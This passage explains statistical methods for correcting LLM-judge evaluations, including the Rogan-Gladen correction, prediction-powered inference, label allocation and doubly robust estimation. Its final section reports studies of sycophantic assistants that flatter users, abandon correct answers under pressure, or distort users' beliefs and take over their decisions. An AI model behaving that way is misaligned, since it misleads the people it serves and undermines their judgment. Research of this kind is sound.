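With p = 0.60, q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9, this gives 0.30/0.60 = 0.50, the true score. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. The paper estimates q0 and q1 from a calibration set, a smaller sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded.

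Three estimates go into the correction, and each adds uncertainty. If the judge alone graded n answers, and the calibration set contains m1 answers that people accepted and m0 that they rejected, the variance of the corrected score is roughly

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² · q0(1 − q0)/m0 + t² · q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)².

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration group, which keeps the interval from becoming too narrow when the judge happens to make no errors in a small sample.

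More automatic grading shrinks only the first term. With 10,000 judged answers and a calibration set of 100 good and 100 bad ones, the example above gives 0.50 plus or minus 0.09. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels, and dividing by J² magnifies it. If those 200 labels were a random sample of the system's answers, ignoring the judge and averaging them would give a more precise estimate, with a margin of plus or minus 0.07.

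Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is better than using human labels alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the number of judged answers is unlimited, both must exceed about 0.854 even in the most favourable case, a true score of 0.50. If both are 0.9, the correction is better for true scores between about 0.17 and 0.83. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

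In simulations with the judge from the example, intervals around the corrected score contained the true score close to 95 per cent of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did. On Chatbot Arena, the correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models tested, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate systems of similar quality.

The same algebra can be used to test whether a system meets a safety limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of answers the judge flags. If a judge flags 90 per cent of real failures and 10 per cent of good answers, a 5 per cent limit on failures becomes 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 14 per cent flagged. The paper then lowers the limit on flagged answers to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In its tests, every practical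 method certified safe systems clearly less often than a method given the exact error rates.

### Calibration on different answers

Human labels are expensive, so a tester may want to reuse an old calibration set for a new system. Lee and colleagues show that their correction allows this as long as the judge's acceptance rate for good answers is the same in both sets, and so is its rate for bad answers, even if the share of good answers differs.

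If the old labels come from a system whose true score was 0.75, the judge in the example also scores that system 0.75 and appears unbiased. Subtracting this bias of zero would leave a new system's score of 0.60 unchanged, although its true score is 0.50. The inverted formula gives 0.50, because q0 and q1 are the same for both systems.

The condition fails if the judge treats the two systems differently. In the earlier table, the judge gave system B a score of 0.535. Correcting it with the error rates from system A gives 0.235/0.60 = 0.39, but the true score is 0.55. The correction widens B's apparent gap behind A from 6.5 points to almost 11. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of request could break their assumption, and suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as long and short answers.

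### Prediction-powered inference

A second method does not need the judge's error rates. It starts from an identity: the average human verdict equals the average judge verdict minus the judge bias. Prediction-powered inference estimates the judge's average from a large sample and its bias from a small one that people have also graded:

estimate = judge's average on the large sample − (judge's average on the small sample − human average on the small sample).

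Suppose the judge's average score is 0.60 on 10,000 cases. On another 100 cases, people's average score is 0.50 and the judge's is 0.59. The estimated bias is 0.09, so the corrected score is 0.60 − 0.09 = 0.51.

The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, provided that the 100 cases are a random sample of the same kind as the 10,000. The judge's quality affects only the precision. If s is the human verdict and j the judge's, the variance is

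Var(j)/N + Var(j − s)/n,

where N is the number of cases graded by the judge alone and n the number that people graded too. The first term becomes negligible as N grows. The second is small only if the judge and people tend to differ by the same amount on every case.

In the example, if the judge accepted 14 of the 50 answers people rejected and rejected 5 of the 50 they accepted, the estimate is 0.51 plus or minus 0.084. That margin is slightly narrower than the 0.098 from the 100 human verdicts alone. If the judge had wrongly accepted 24 and wrongly rejected 15, its average and bias would be the same, but the margin would be about 0.12, which is worse than using the human verdicts alone.

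A weight on the judge's contribution prevents this. Rearranging the estimate and adding a weight w gives

human average + w · (judge's average on the large sample − judge's average on the small sample).

The bracket shows whether the 100 cases were harder or easier than usual, judging by the judge's scores. Here the judge scored the small sample 0.01 lower than the large one, so the human average on the small sample is probably a little low too. A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores.

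With unlimited judge scores, the variance is Var(s − w · j)/n. Expanding it gives

[Var(s) − 2w · Cov(s, j) + w² · Var(j)] / n,

which is smallest at w = Cov(s, j)/Var(j), the slope of a regression of human verdicts on the judge's. Substituting this weight leaves

Var(s) · (1 − r²) / n,

where r is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between human and judge verdicts. Human labels alone would reach this precision only with n/(1 − r²) cases. Adding the judge therefore multiplies the value of the human sample by 1/(1 − r²).

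| Correlation r | What 100 human labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 104 |
| 0.37 | 116 |
| 0.50 | 133 |
| 0.71 | 202 |
| 0.90 | 526 |

A correlation of 0.37 adds only about 16 per cent to the sample. That is about the best correlation any judge achieved on the personalised answers discussed earlier, though that figure was a rank correlation. A tester needs a correlation of 0.71 to double the sample. More judge scores would not raise these figures, because they already assume an unlimited supply.

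A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a useful correlation. Suppose people accept 95 per cent of answers and a judge accepts 95 per cent at random. They agree on 90.5 per cent of cases and the judge has no bias, but the correlation is zero and the judge adds no information. Dorner and colleagues suggest replacing the agreement rate with the average of sensitivity and specificity, which gives this judge 0.5, the same as guessing.

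### Comparing the corrections

The inverted formula is also a weighted estimate of this kind, with a weight of 1/J, when it uses the same labelled cases. The table applies each method to the example, assuming the 14 wrong acceptances and 5 wrong rejections:

| Method | Weight on the judge | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.500 | ± 0.098 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 0.63 | 0.506 | ± 0.076 |
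| Prediction-powered inference, unweighted | 1 | 0.510 | ± 0.084 |
| Inverted formula | 1.61 | 0.516 | ± 0.12 |

For yes-or-no verdicts with unlimited judge scores, the best weight is the share of the judge's accepted answers that people also accept, minus the share of its rejected answers that people accept. Here that is 45/59 − 5/41 = 0.64. The table shows 0.63 because the judge scored only 10,000 cases. As a difference between two shares, the best weight can't exceed 1, while the inverted formula's weight, 1/J, can't be less than 1. The inverted formula therefore gives an imperfect judge too much weight, and the excess grows as the judge gets worse.

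Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that even unweighted prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the inverted formula in large samples. They also show that no method can be more precise than the weighted version for yes-or-no verdicts. For grades on a scale, a tester can sometimes get a more precise result by estimating the average human rating for each judge rating. The inverted formula's remaining advantage is that it can reuse labels from another system, if the judge's error rates are the same for both systems.

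Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when they don't. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions with known answers in mathematics and biology, and Mistral Large judged whether each answer was correct. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals:

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
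| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Inverted formula, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Inverted formula, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma had a modest lead, but the correction with shared error rates showed it losing by a very large margin, with apparent certainty. The judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Prediction-powered inference identified the right winner but overstated the lead by 10 points, and its interval did not contain the true value. With so weak a judge, that estimate depends almost entirely on the labelled questions, which may have favoured Gemma by chance.

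Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system before sharing any labels between them. In biology, that check would have given clear warning against sharing. In mathematics, the difference in J between the two models could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still ranked one above the other even though the models were equally good. So when systems are close, passing the check is not enough to justify sharing labels.

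When there are very few human labels, it may be worth accepting a little bias to get a steadier estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true score and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a range that is plausible given the labelled data. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9 per cent. Applying the method separately to cases where the judge was more confident and cases where it was less confident reduced the error by up to about 30 per cent compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were the fewest labels.

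### The factor-of-two limit

People most want automatic grading for the newest systems, which may be better at the task than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that this limits how many human labels a judge can save. If the judge's agreement rate is at least 0.5 but no higher than the system's true score, r² is at most one half, so using the judge helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels. For yes-or-no verdicts on randomly chosen cases, no other unbiased method does better if it uses only the human and judge verdicts and ignores the content of each case.

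The proof is short once we convert the judge's verdict into a probability. Let c be the probability that people accept an answer, given the judge's verdict on it.

1. The variance in human verdicts that the judge leaves unexplained is the average of c(1 − c).
2. A verdict drawn at random with probability c would match the human one with probability c² + (1 − c)², which equals 1 − 2c(1 − c). If the average match rate is a, the unexplained variance is therefore (1 − a)/2.
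3. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge's agreement rate is no higher than t, then a is no higher than t either. The unexplained variance is thus at least (1 − t)/2.
4. The total variance of a yes-or-no verdict is t(1 − t). The unexplained share is at least (1 − t)/2 divided by t(1 − t), which is 1/(2t).
5. The explained share is r², so 1/(1 − r²) is at most 2t, which can't exceed 2.

A system with a true score of 0.9 shows where the limit comes from. It fails on 10 of every 100 answers, and a judge that agrees with human labels 90 per cent of the time also makes 10 errors. The judge is most informative when it catches all 10 failures and its errors are all good answers wrongly flagged. Even then, half its flags are wrong, and combining its scores with 100 human labels gives the same precision as 180 human labels alone.

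The judge has to make fewer errors than the system to escape this limit. If it makes a fraction e of the system's errors, the cap rises to 2/e, so a judge with a tenth as many errors could in principle multiply the labels by 20. Such a judge is plausible where checking the work is much easier than doing it, or where a developer has plenty of data for training a specialised judge.

In practice the gains were often well below two. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found a factor above two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as judge on MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot answers, the factor stayed below two for all six models. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and better ones will have higher correlations on many tasks. The theorem applies regardless of the year, because it is about how the judge compares with the system it judges.

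### When the task is one person's taste

On a knowledge test, the system's score and the judge's agreement rate both measure skill at answering the same questions. In matters of taste, the system's score measures how often a person likes its answers, while the judge's agreement rate measures how often it correctly predicts whether the person will like them. If an easy-going user likes 95 per cent of an assistant's answers, a judge that correctly predicts 90 per cent of that user's verdicts falls under the limit, even though the assistant may not understand the user any better than the judge does.

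In a contest between two equally good assistants, each wins half the time, so the true score is 0.5. Any judge that does better than chance is then "more accurate" than the system, and the theorem sets no limit. But the correlation still does. If the judge's errors favour neither assistant, r is twice its accuracy minus 1:

| Judge predicts the person's choice | Correlation r | What 100 choices are worth |
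|---|---|---|
| 68% of the time | 0.36 | 115 |
| 73% | 0.46 | 127 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 196 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 278 |

The accuracies in the first two rows are close to those that the best personalised reward model and GPT-4 achieved, in separate tests, when predicting PRISM participants' choices. A judge with that accuracy is a modest supplement to asking people.

People's own inconsistency also limits the gain. If 10 per cent of a person's recorded choices differ from their settled preference, even a judge that always predicts that preference can make 100 recorded choices worth at most 278. Lee and colleagues note the related problem that their method treats the human verdict as the truth. Where people disagree, a tester first has to decide whose verdict the score should estimate.

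That decision matters for claims about fit. In the earlier invented example of novices and experts, simulated users rated assistant A at 90 per cent in both groups, while people rated it at 90 and 40 per cent, or 70 overall. Prediction-powered inference on the whole sample would estimate the bias at 20 points and give the correct overall rating of 70. Subtracting the same 20 points within each group would also give 70 for each, which is wrong in both cases. Each group therefore needs its own human labels, and so does each person if the claim is about one person. If simulated and human ratings have a correlation of 0.37, adding simulated ratings to ten ratings from one user gives less precision than twelve ratings from that user would.

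### When bias can be identified at all

All these corrections need human labels. Many researchers instead try to remove a known bias using only the judge's verdicts, for example by estimating how strongly the judge prefers long answers and subtracting the effect. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that the judge's comparisons alone can't provide this estimate.

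They extend the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in score into a probability of winning. The difference between answers A and B is now

(quality of A − quality of B) + c · (length of A − length of B) + k,

where c is the judge's preference for length and k its preference for the answer shown first. Suppose A is one unit longer than B, the order of presentation has no effect, and the judge's choices imply a difference of 1 in A's favour. A could be better by 1, with no length preference. The two could be equally good, with a length preference of 1. Or A could be worse by 1, with a length preference of 2. All three explanations predict the same verdicts.

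More answers and comparisons don't help determine c, because adding any multiple of length to every answer's quality and subtracting that multiple from c leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. Xu and colleagues confirmed on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges that changing c made no difference to how well the model fitted, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Position bias can be separated from quality because a tester can show the same pair in both orders, which moves k to the other answer while the quality of both stays the same.

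Statistical software will still return a value for c, because the usual method adds the assumption that quality and length are unrelated. Whether the correction helps depends on whether that assumption is true. Xu and colleagues first built items from true and false statements and added empty elaboration to some at random, so length was unrelated to quality. The judges had to find the best five of 30 items. The correction raised the share of these items that five cheaper judges found by 20 to 32 percentage points. It changed nothing for most of the stronger judges, because they already found all five items.

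In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, people tended to rate longer summaries higher, and the same correction lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52 to 43 per cent. The judge's bias towards length partly matched people's own preference, so removing it also removed information about what they wanted. In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

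Self-preference is also hard to separate from quality in written text, so Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges score selections instead. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding authorship should remove the effect of labels, but not the preference for familiar text described earlier.

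One way to identify a judge's length preference is to have it compare a short and an elaborated version of the same content. Xu and colleagues did this and assumed that both versions had the same quality. The quality terms then cancel, which leaves the length preference and the position effect. This measures how strongly the judge responds to elaboration, but not whether the response is a mistake, because some users want the fuller version and for them the two aren't equally good. To find out, a tester would also have to show both versions to the users.

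The other remedy is to check the correction against a few trusted comparisons and apply it only if it agrees with them at least as well as the raw verdicts do. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. The trials reused only 60 sets of items, so Xu and colleagues put the upper limit on the failure rate at 6 per cent of sets. With 40 comparisons, the rule applied a helpful correction only 59 per cent of the time.

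Xu and colleagues allow the trusted comparisons to come from people or from a stronger judge, but a stronger judge can share the bias being corrected. On Nectar, a dataset that takes its correct rankings from GPT-4, removing the length preference lowered the score from 58 to 52 per cent. GPT-4 also rewards detail, so that result can't show whether people would have preferred the longer answers.

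## How to collect and use fresh human choices

All of these corrections take the human verdicts as given. Someone first has to decide whose judgments to collect, which data to keep separate, where to use a limited number of labels, and what to ask.

### Who judges

The person who made a request knows what they needed and whether the answer helped, and much of this never appears in the transcript. But they may miss a factual error. An expert who reads the transcript can catch the error but has to guess what the person needed. A role-player, like the participants in the τ-bench studies, has a real conversation, but about somebody else's problem.

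Teams often have outsiders score transcripts for qualities such as satisfaction, trust and rapport. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) found that many of these scores reflected one general impression. A team that asks outsiders ten questions about a user's experience may therefore learn little more than it would from asking one.

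Experts can still match users' ratings more closely than an LLM judge does. In *Substance over Style* (2025), people rated their conversations with AI coaches, and then three experts and an automatic rater scored the same 155 transcripts. Experts and users agreed better with each other than with the automatic rater, although agreement was only low to moderate. *User Review Writing via Interview with Dialogue Systems* (2026) tested a system that interviews people, writes their reviews and predicts their ratings. Its predictions were closer to outsiders' ratings than to its interviewees' ratings. The LLM judge's ratings in the ConvApparel study were also closer to outsiders' ratings than to users'.

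Users' own answers are noisy too. In a pilot for *AttuneBench* (2026), one participant tried, weeks later, to reproduce their answers about their own conversation. They matched 60 per cent of their earlier choices between pairs of responses, slightly below the 64 per cent they averaged when predicting other people's choices. This is only one person and one conversation, but it shows why a team should repeat some questions.

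Who should judge depends on the claim. Claims about satisfaction or fit should be judged by the person served, and claims about correctness by an expert or against a known answer. Role-players are useful for situations too rare or dangerous to wait for.

### What to hold out

A team needs one set of human judgments to build the proxy and another to test it. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even reading a judge's mistakes and adjusting its prompt counts as building. Suppose a judge overrates a system by 9 points. The team edits the prompt until the bias on its 100 labelled cases falls to 3 points, but the edits mostly fit those cases, and the bias elsewhere stays at 9. A correction based on the 100 cases will subtract only 3 points, so the system will still be overrated by 6 points on other cases.

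The correction is needed even when agreement on the test set is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still led to false findings of a difference about 37 per cent of the time, compared with the accepted rate of 5 per cent. Having the judge grade thousands of answers shrinks the margin of error but doesn't remove the bias, so even a small bias towards one system looks like a real difference.

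Which users to hold out depends on what the test is meant to show. A company that wants to know how an assistant will serve new customers should test it with people whose choices weren't used to build it. To find out whether a personalised assistant suits its existing users, the company needs new choices from those same people. Tasks should also be divided between building and testing by topic or whole conversation, because otherwise two wordings of the same request would end up on both sides of the split.

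Human labels can go out of date as users' requests, their tastes and the models change. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, notes that the correction can fail if the human labels and the judge's cases come from different periods. A team that reuses last spring's labels would be correcting for the judge's errors on last spring's requests.

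### Where to spend the labels

For an overall score, the usual rule is to give each group labels in proportion to its share of users multiplied by the standard deviation of their verdicts. This minimises the variance of the total but can leave a small group with too few labels. Suppose 80 per cent of users are novices and 20 per cent are professionals, and each group is evenly split between two assistants. With 200 choices to collect, the 95 per cent margins in percentage points are:

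| Novices and professionals asked | Novices | Professionals | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 and 40 | ± 7.7 | ± 15.5 | ± 6.9 |
| 100 and 100 | ± 9.8 | ± 9.8 | ± 8.1 |

Using groups of equal size makes the overall score about one point less precise, but the professionals' score almost six points more precise. This is worthwhile if the team wants to make a claim about each group. The team then has to weight the groups by 80 and 20 per cent to get the overall score.

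The same rule applies to difficulty. When a judge supplies most of the scores, the relevant standard deviation is that of the difference between human and judge verdicts. If this is 0.1 on easy requests and 0.5 on hard ones, and both are equally common, the hard requests should get five times as many labels. The team should set the difficulty levels using separate data to avoid the regression to the mean that complicates the τ-bench results. It should then sample at random within each level.

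Comparing two systems on the same requests usually reduces the number of human labels needed. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested this on six sets of machine translations in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* With human scores alone, using different inputs for each system raised the variance of the comparison by 16 to 181 per cent on average. When both systems answer the same requests, the share of human labels that a judge can save is roughly the squared correlation between the difference in the systems' human scores and the difference in their judge scores. A judge therefore saves no labels if its scores track how hard the requests are but not which system handles them better.

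Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or condition, and his software reports no corrected results below 15. Even 15 labels can change which version scores higher. In a demonstration with artificial data, a judge biased toward long answers scored a plain-writing version of an assistant 0.08 points lower than the original on a 25-point scale. After a correction based on 15 labelled items per version, the plain version was 1.43 points ahead, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32, even though the judge's agreement with the human labels had looked excellent at 0.83. Gao, Sicilia and Shi found that the standard significance test can produce too many false positives in small samples. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random, was more reliable.

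Researchers can also measure a judge's agreement with people using fewer labels by choosing which items people label. *Metric Match*, a method by Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), draws 20 random subsets of the data and compares the judge with other language models on each. It then sends people the subset on which that agreement is closest to its value on the full dataset. This required 32.5 per cent fewer labels than random selection. However, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be right on average, and the method relies on models disagreeing with each other much as they disagree with people. It is a reasonable way to screen judges, but a random sample is safer for the final score.

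### What to ask

Choosing between two unlabeled answers is easy and avoids differences in how people use a rating scale. But the choice shows only which answer is better, and both may be bad. A rating shows how good each answer is, but it is noisier. A team can ask people to choose first, then ask whether each answer would have been good enough.

Hiding the source matters because labels affect people's verdicts. In *Guidance Source Matters* (2025), people analysed data with guidance that was labelled as coming from an AI, an expert or a group of analysts, or that had no stated source. Afterwards, median regret about relying on the guidance was 5.0 for the AI label, 2.0 for both the expert and group labels, and 3.5 for no label.

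A company can record users' behaviour without asking them anything, but that behaviour depends on more than the quality of an answer. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analysed 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a website where visitors compare chatbots. When answers took about 2.7 times as long, the share of visitors who asked a second question fell by an estimated 2 percentage points, from an average of 23 per cent. The share who cast a final vote did not measurably change. A company that scored models by follow-up questions could therefore give a lower score to a model with better answers because it was slower. That may be right for measuring the whole service, but not for comparing the answers.

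### Adding a judge to a small human sample

Divekar's work for Amazon shows how prediction-powered inference can reduce the need for human labels. The first test estimated the share of relevant products among the top four results of a shopping search. With 30 human-annotated queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding judgments by Claude 3 Sonnet on 60,000 more queries reduced it to 3.50. Achieving the same reduction with human labels alone would take (4.45/3.50)², or about 1.6, times as many, which is about 48 queries instead of 30.

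The judgments cost $946 and added as much information as 18 more human-labeled queries, or about $50 per query. Claude 3 Haiku, a cheaper model, cost $79 and lowered the standard error to 3.86, which made 30 labeled queries as informative as about 40. Divekar also found that judging 3,000 queries gave nearly the same precision as judging 60,000, so the larger run was mostly wasted. A team should therefore compare the price of a judge with the price of a few more human labels.

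In a second test, the method ranked three versions of a live search system using 8,400 judge labels and 100 human labels, which took two hours of expert work. An A/B test, in which different customers used different versions, confirmed the ranking, and the winning version raised daily sales by 4.07 per cent. This is good evidence because customers' purchases were independent of both the judge and the annotators. However, it is a single case, and a random guess would pick the best version a third of the time.

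The uncorrected judge could not separate the three versions, perhaps because it shrank the real differences between them. Divekar attributes this to an upward bias that inflated all three scores similarly, but that seems less likely because an equal bias would cancel out in a comparison.

### Choosing comparisons as votes arrive

Public leaderboards need many more votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026, the data on Arena's mathematics leaderboard were compatible with any rank from 1 to 29 for the top model. Showing visitors the pairs of models whose order is least certain makes better use of each vote. But it also makes the choice of pairs depend on earlier votes, which violates an assumption of ordinary methods.

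The method, PP-Rank, works as follows:

1. A visitor submits a request, and the platform draws a pair of models with known probabilities. These can favour close contests, but every pair keeps some minimum chance.
2. The visitor votes, and the vote counts in inverse proportion to the pair's probability. A vote on a pair that had a 2 per cent chance counts ten times as much as one on a pair with a 20 per cent chance.
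3. An LLM judge predicts the votes for all pairs on a large pool of other requests. The human votes correct these predictions, with the same weights.
4. The program computes intervals for all the differences between models at once. It certifies that one model is better than another only if the whole interval is on one side of zero.

The weights in step 2 are necessary because a single score per model never describes people's preferences perfectly. A model might beat a strong rival more often than its other results suggest. If the platform shows that pair constantly, those results have too much influence on the scores, and the ranking comes to depend on the platform's schedule. In a test with ten models, standard prediction-powered inference did not account for the schedule, and for at least one pair its 90 per cent intervals never contained the true difference. PP-Rank's intervals contained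 the true difference at least 88 per cent of the time for every pair.

In this experiment, a reward model supplied the votes in place of people, and the judge's score was the average of ten language models' scores. With 10,000 votes and pairs chosen at random, the votes alone correctly certified the best model in 38 per cent of trials. Choosing pairs adaptively raised this to 52 per cent, and adding the judge raised it to 74 per cent. If reward models and LLM judges share preferences that people lack, adding the judge will help less with real voters.

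Sargent and colleagues also prove that a platform can't phase out human votes. If people's votes are partly unpredictable and the chance of showing a pair falls to zero, no well-behaved estimator can keep improving at the usual rate, however good the judge is. A good judge only reduces the number of comparisons needed. In an artificial test that allowed cheap comparisons to replace expensive ones, costs fell by 53 per cent with a perfect judge, 14 per cent with a mediocre one and almost nothing with a useless one.

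### Using the judge only where it helps

A judge may predict people well on some requests and badly on others. Suppose half the requests are about code, where the judge's verdicts correlate with people's at 0.6, and half are about poetry, where the correlation is −0.6. If all verdicts are evenly split, the overall correlation is zero, and weighted prediction-powered inference will give the judge zero weight. Using the judge only on code makes 100 human labels as informative as about 122 labels without the judge.

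Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, built a method around this idea. They took 39,716 human choices from Chatbot Arena and asked GPT-5.2 which answer was better. It matched 68.34 per cent of the human choices overall and 72.05 per cent of the 5,360 that involved an older model, GPT-4-1106-Preview. They wanted to estimate how often people preferred that older model. People chose it 76 per cent of the time, so always choosing it would have matched them more often than GPT-5.2 did. The correlation between GPT-5.2's verdicts and people's was only 0.18, so 100 human labels combined with its verdicts gave an estimate about as precise as 103 human labels alone.

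Xu and Sun then trained a simple classifier to predict, from the text of the request and answers, whether GPT-5.2 would agree with the human choice. Their estimate uses GPT-5.2's choices only where the classifier predicts agreement. The same filter applies to cases with and without human labels, so GPT-5.2's average error still cancels. In repeated draws of 100 to 500 human-labelled comparisons, the filtered method had a lower average squared error than human labels alone or either standard form of prediction-powered inference.

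The classifier also has to be trained on human choices. A small team has to include those in its budget and should keep them separate from the final test, for the same reason as when tuning a judge. The method therefore suits a platform with a large archive of votes better than a team that has none.

### When the human sample is unrepresentative

The methods so far need human labels from a random sample of the cases that matter. Often the available raters are crowd workers who are younger and better educated than the product's users, and some drop out. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine such a sample with persona ratings, which are scores by a language model told to answer as a person with given characteristics. The method has five steps:

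1. Collect human ratings, and record each rater's characteristics and the content they rated.
2. Have the language model produce persona ratings for these cases and for a sample that represents the real users and their conversations.
3. Train a model on the human ratings to predict a rating from the rater's characteristics, the content and the persona rating. Average its predictions over the representative sample.
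4. Estimate a weight for each human rating. The weight is high if that kind of rater and content is more common among real users than in the human sample, or if such raters often drop out.
5. Multiply each prediction error (the human rating minus the predicted one) by its weight, and add the average to the result of step 3.

In symbols, the estimate is

average of μ over the target sample + average of α · (Y − μ) over the human sample,

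where Y is the human rating, μ the prediction and α the weight. The program trains both models on one part of the data and applies them to another, then rotates the parts, so that neither model corrects cases it learned from.

Suppose 80 per cent of raters are young and 20 per cent old, but real users are half and half. Young people rate the assistant 70 on average and old people 50, so the true average among users is 60. A poor prediction model predicts 70 for the young and 60 for the old. The correct weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for young raters and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for old raters.

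| | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions, right weights | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Right predictions, all weights 1 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Wrong predictions, all weights 1 | 65 | −2 | 63 |

Statisticians call the method doubly robust because either model can make up for errors in the other. More exactly, the intervals are valid if the product of the two models' errors shrinks fast enough as the data grow, so two fairly good models are also enough. Poor persona ratings don't invalidate the result, but they make good predictions harder to achieve.

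The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content the same way in both populations. This assumption is the method's weak point when testing whether an assistant serves its users. A 70-year-old crowd worker who reads a patient's conversation may judge it differently from the 70-year-old patient, and weighting by age won't correct that. The human sample must also include some raters of every kind, because weighting can't make up for a group that is missing entirely.

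Guerdan and colleagues tested how often 95 per cent intervals contained the true average:

| Method | Artificial data | PRISM conversations | DICES conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two separate models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

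The last two rows differ in how they obtain the weights. One estimates how common each case is and how likely its rater is to drop out, then divides one estimate by the other, which magnifies small errors. The other learns the ratio in one step. The PRISM column is weaker evidence than it appears, because GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings. DICES, a collection of chatbot safety ratings, has ratings from real people, and even the best method fell short of 95 per cent on it.

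### When people prefer flattery

A critic could accept all of this and still object to the goal. People's immediate choices are noisy and can reward an assistant for agreeing with the user, so a proxy that checks accuracy or applies considered principles might serve people better than their own votes do. Recent experiments support this objection.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which to continue with. They chose the flattering one 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people rated flattering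 responses about 9 per cent higher in quality, in imagined situations and live conversations alike. The flattering AI also made people in conflicts less willing to repair the relationship.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared approval with accuracy more directly. They tested GPT-5.4-mini unmodified and with instructions to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering. When a simulated user pressed the model to change its answers to factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the unmodified model 59.6 per cent and the strongly flattering version 8.7 per cent. In two studies with about 200 people each, participants discussed policy or got feedback on emails, and rated the objective version the least respectful and satisfying.

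But neither flattering version was rated significantly higher than the unmodified model, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7 per cent of the time on one test. Participants may also have disliked the objective version's manner rather than its accuracy. The final emails did not differ significantly in quality. However, GPT-5.6 Sol did the grading, and with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference.

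Records of ordinary use support the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, make value judgments for them or take over personal decisions. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In separate feedback data, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. Some users later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

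These results are a strong reason not to rely on immediate approval, but not a strong reason to replace people with a proxy, because a reward model trained on immediate choices learns the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless responses sometimes favoured riskier responses. Written principles avoid that source of error, but a developer still needs evidence that they serve the people concerned. Developers should also check facts against known answers alongside users' judgments, because the truth of an answer doesn't depend on what the user thinks of it.

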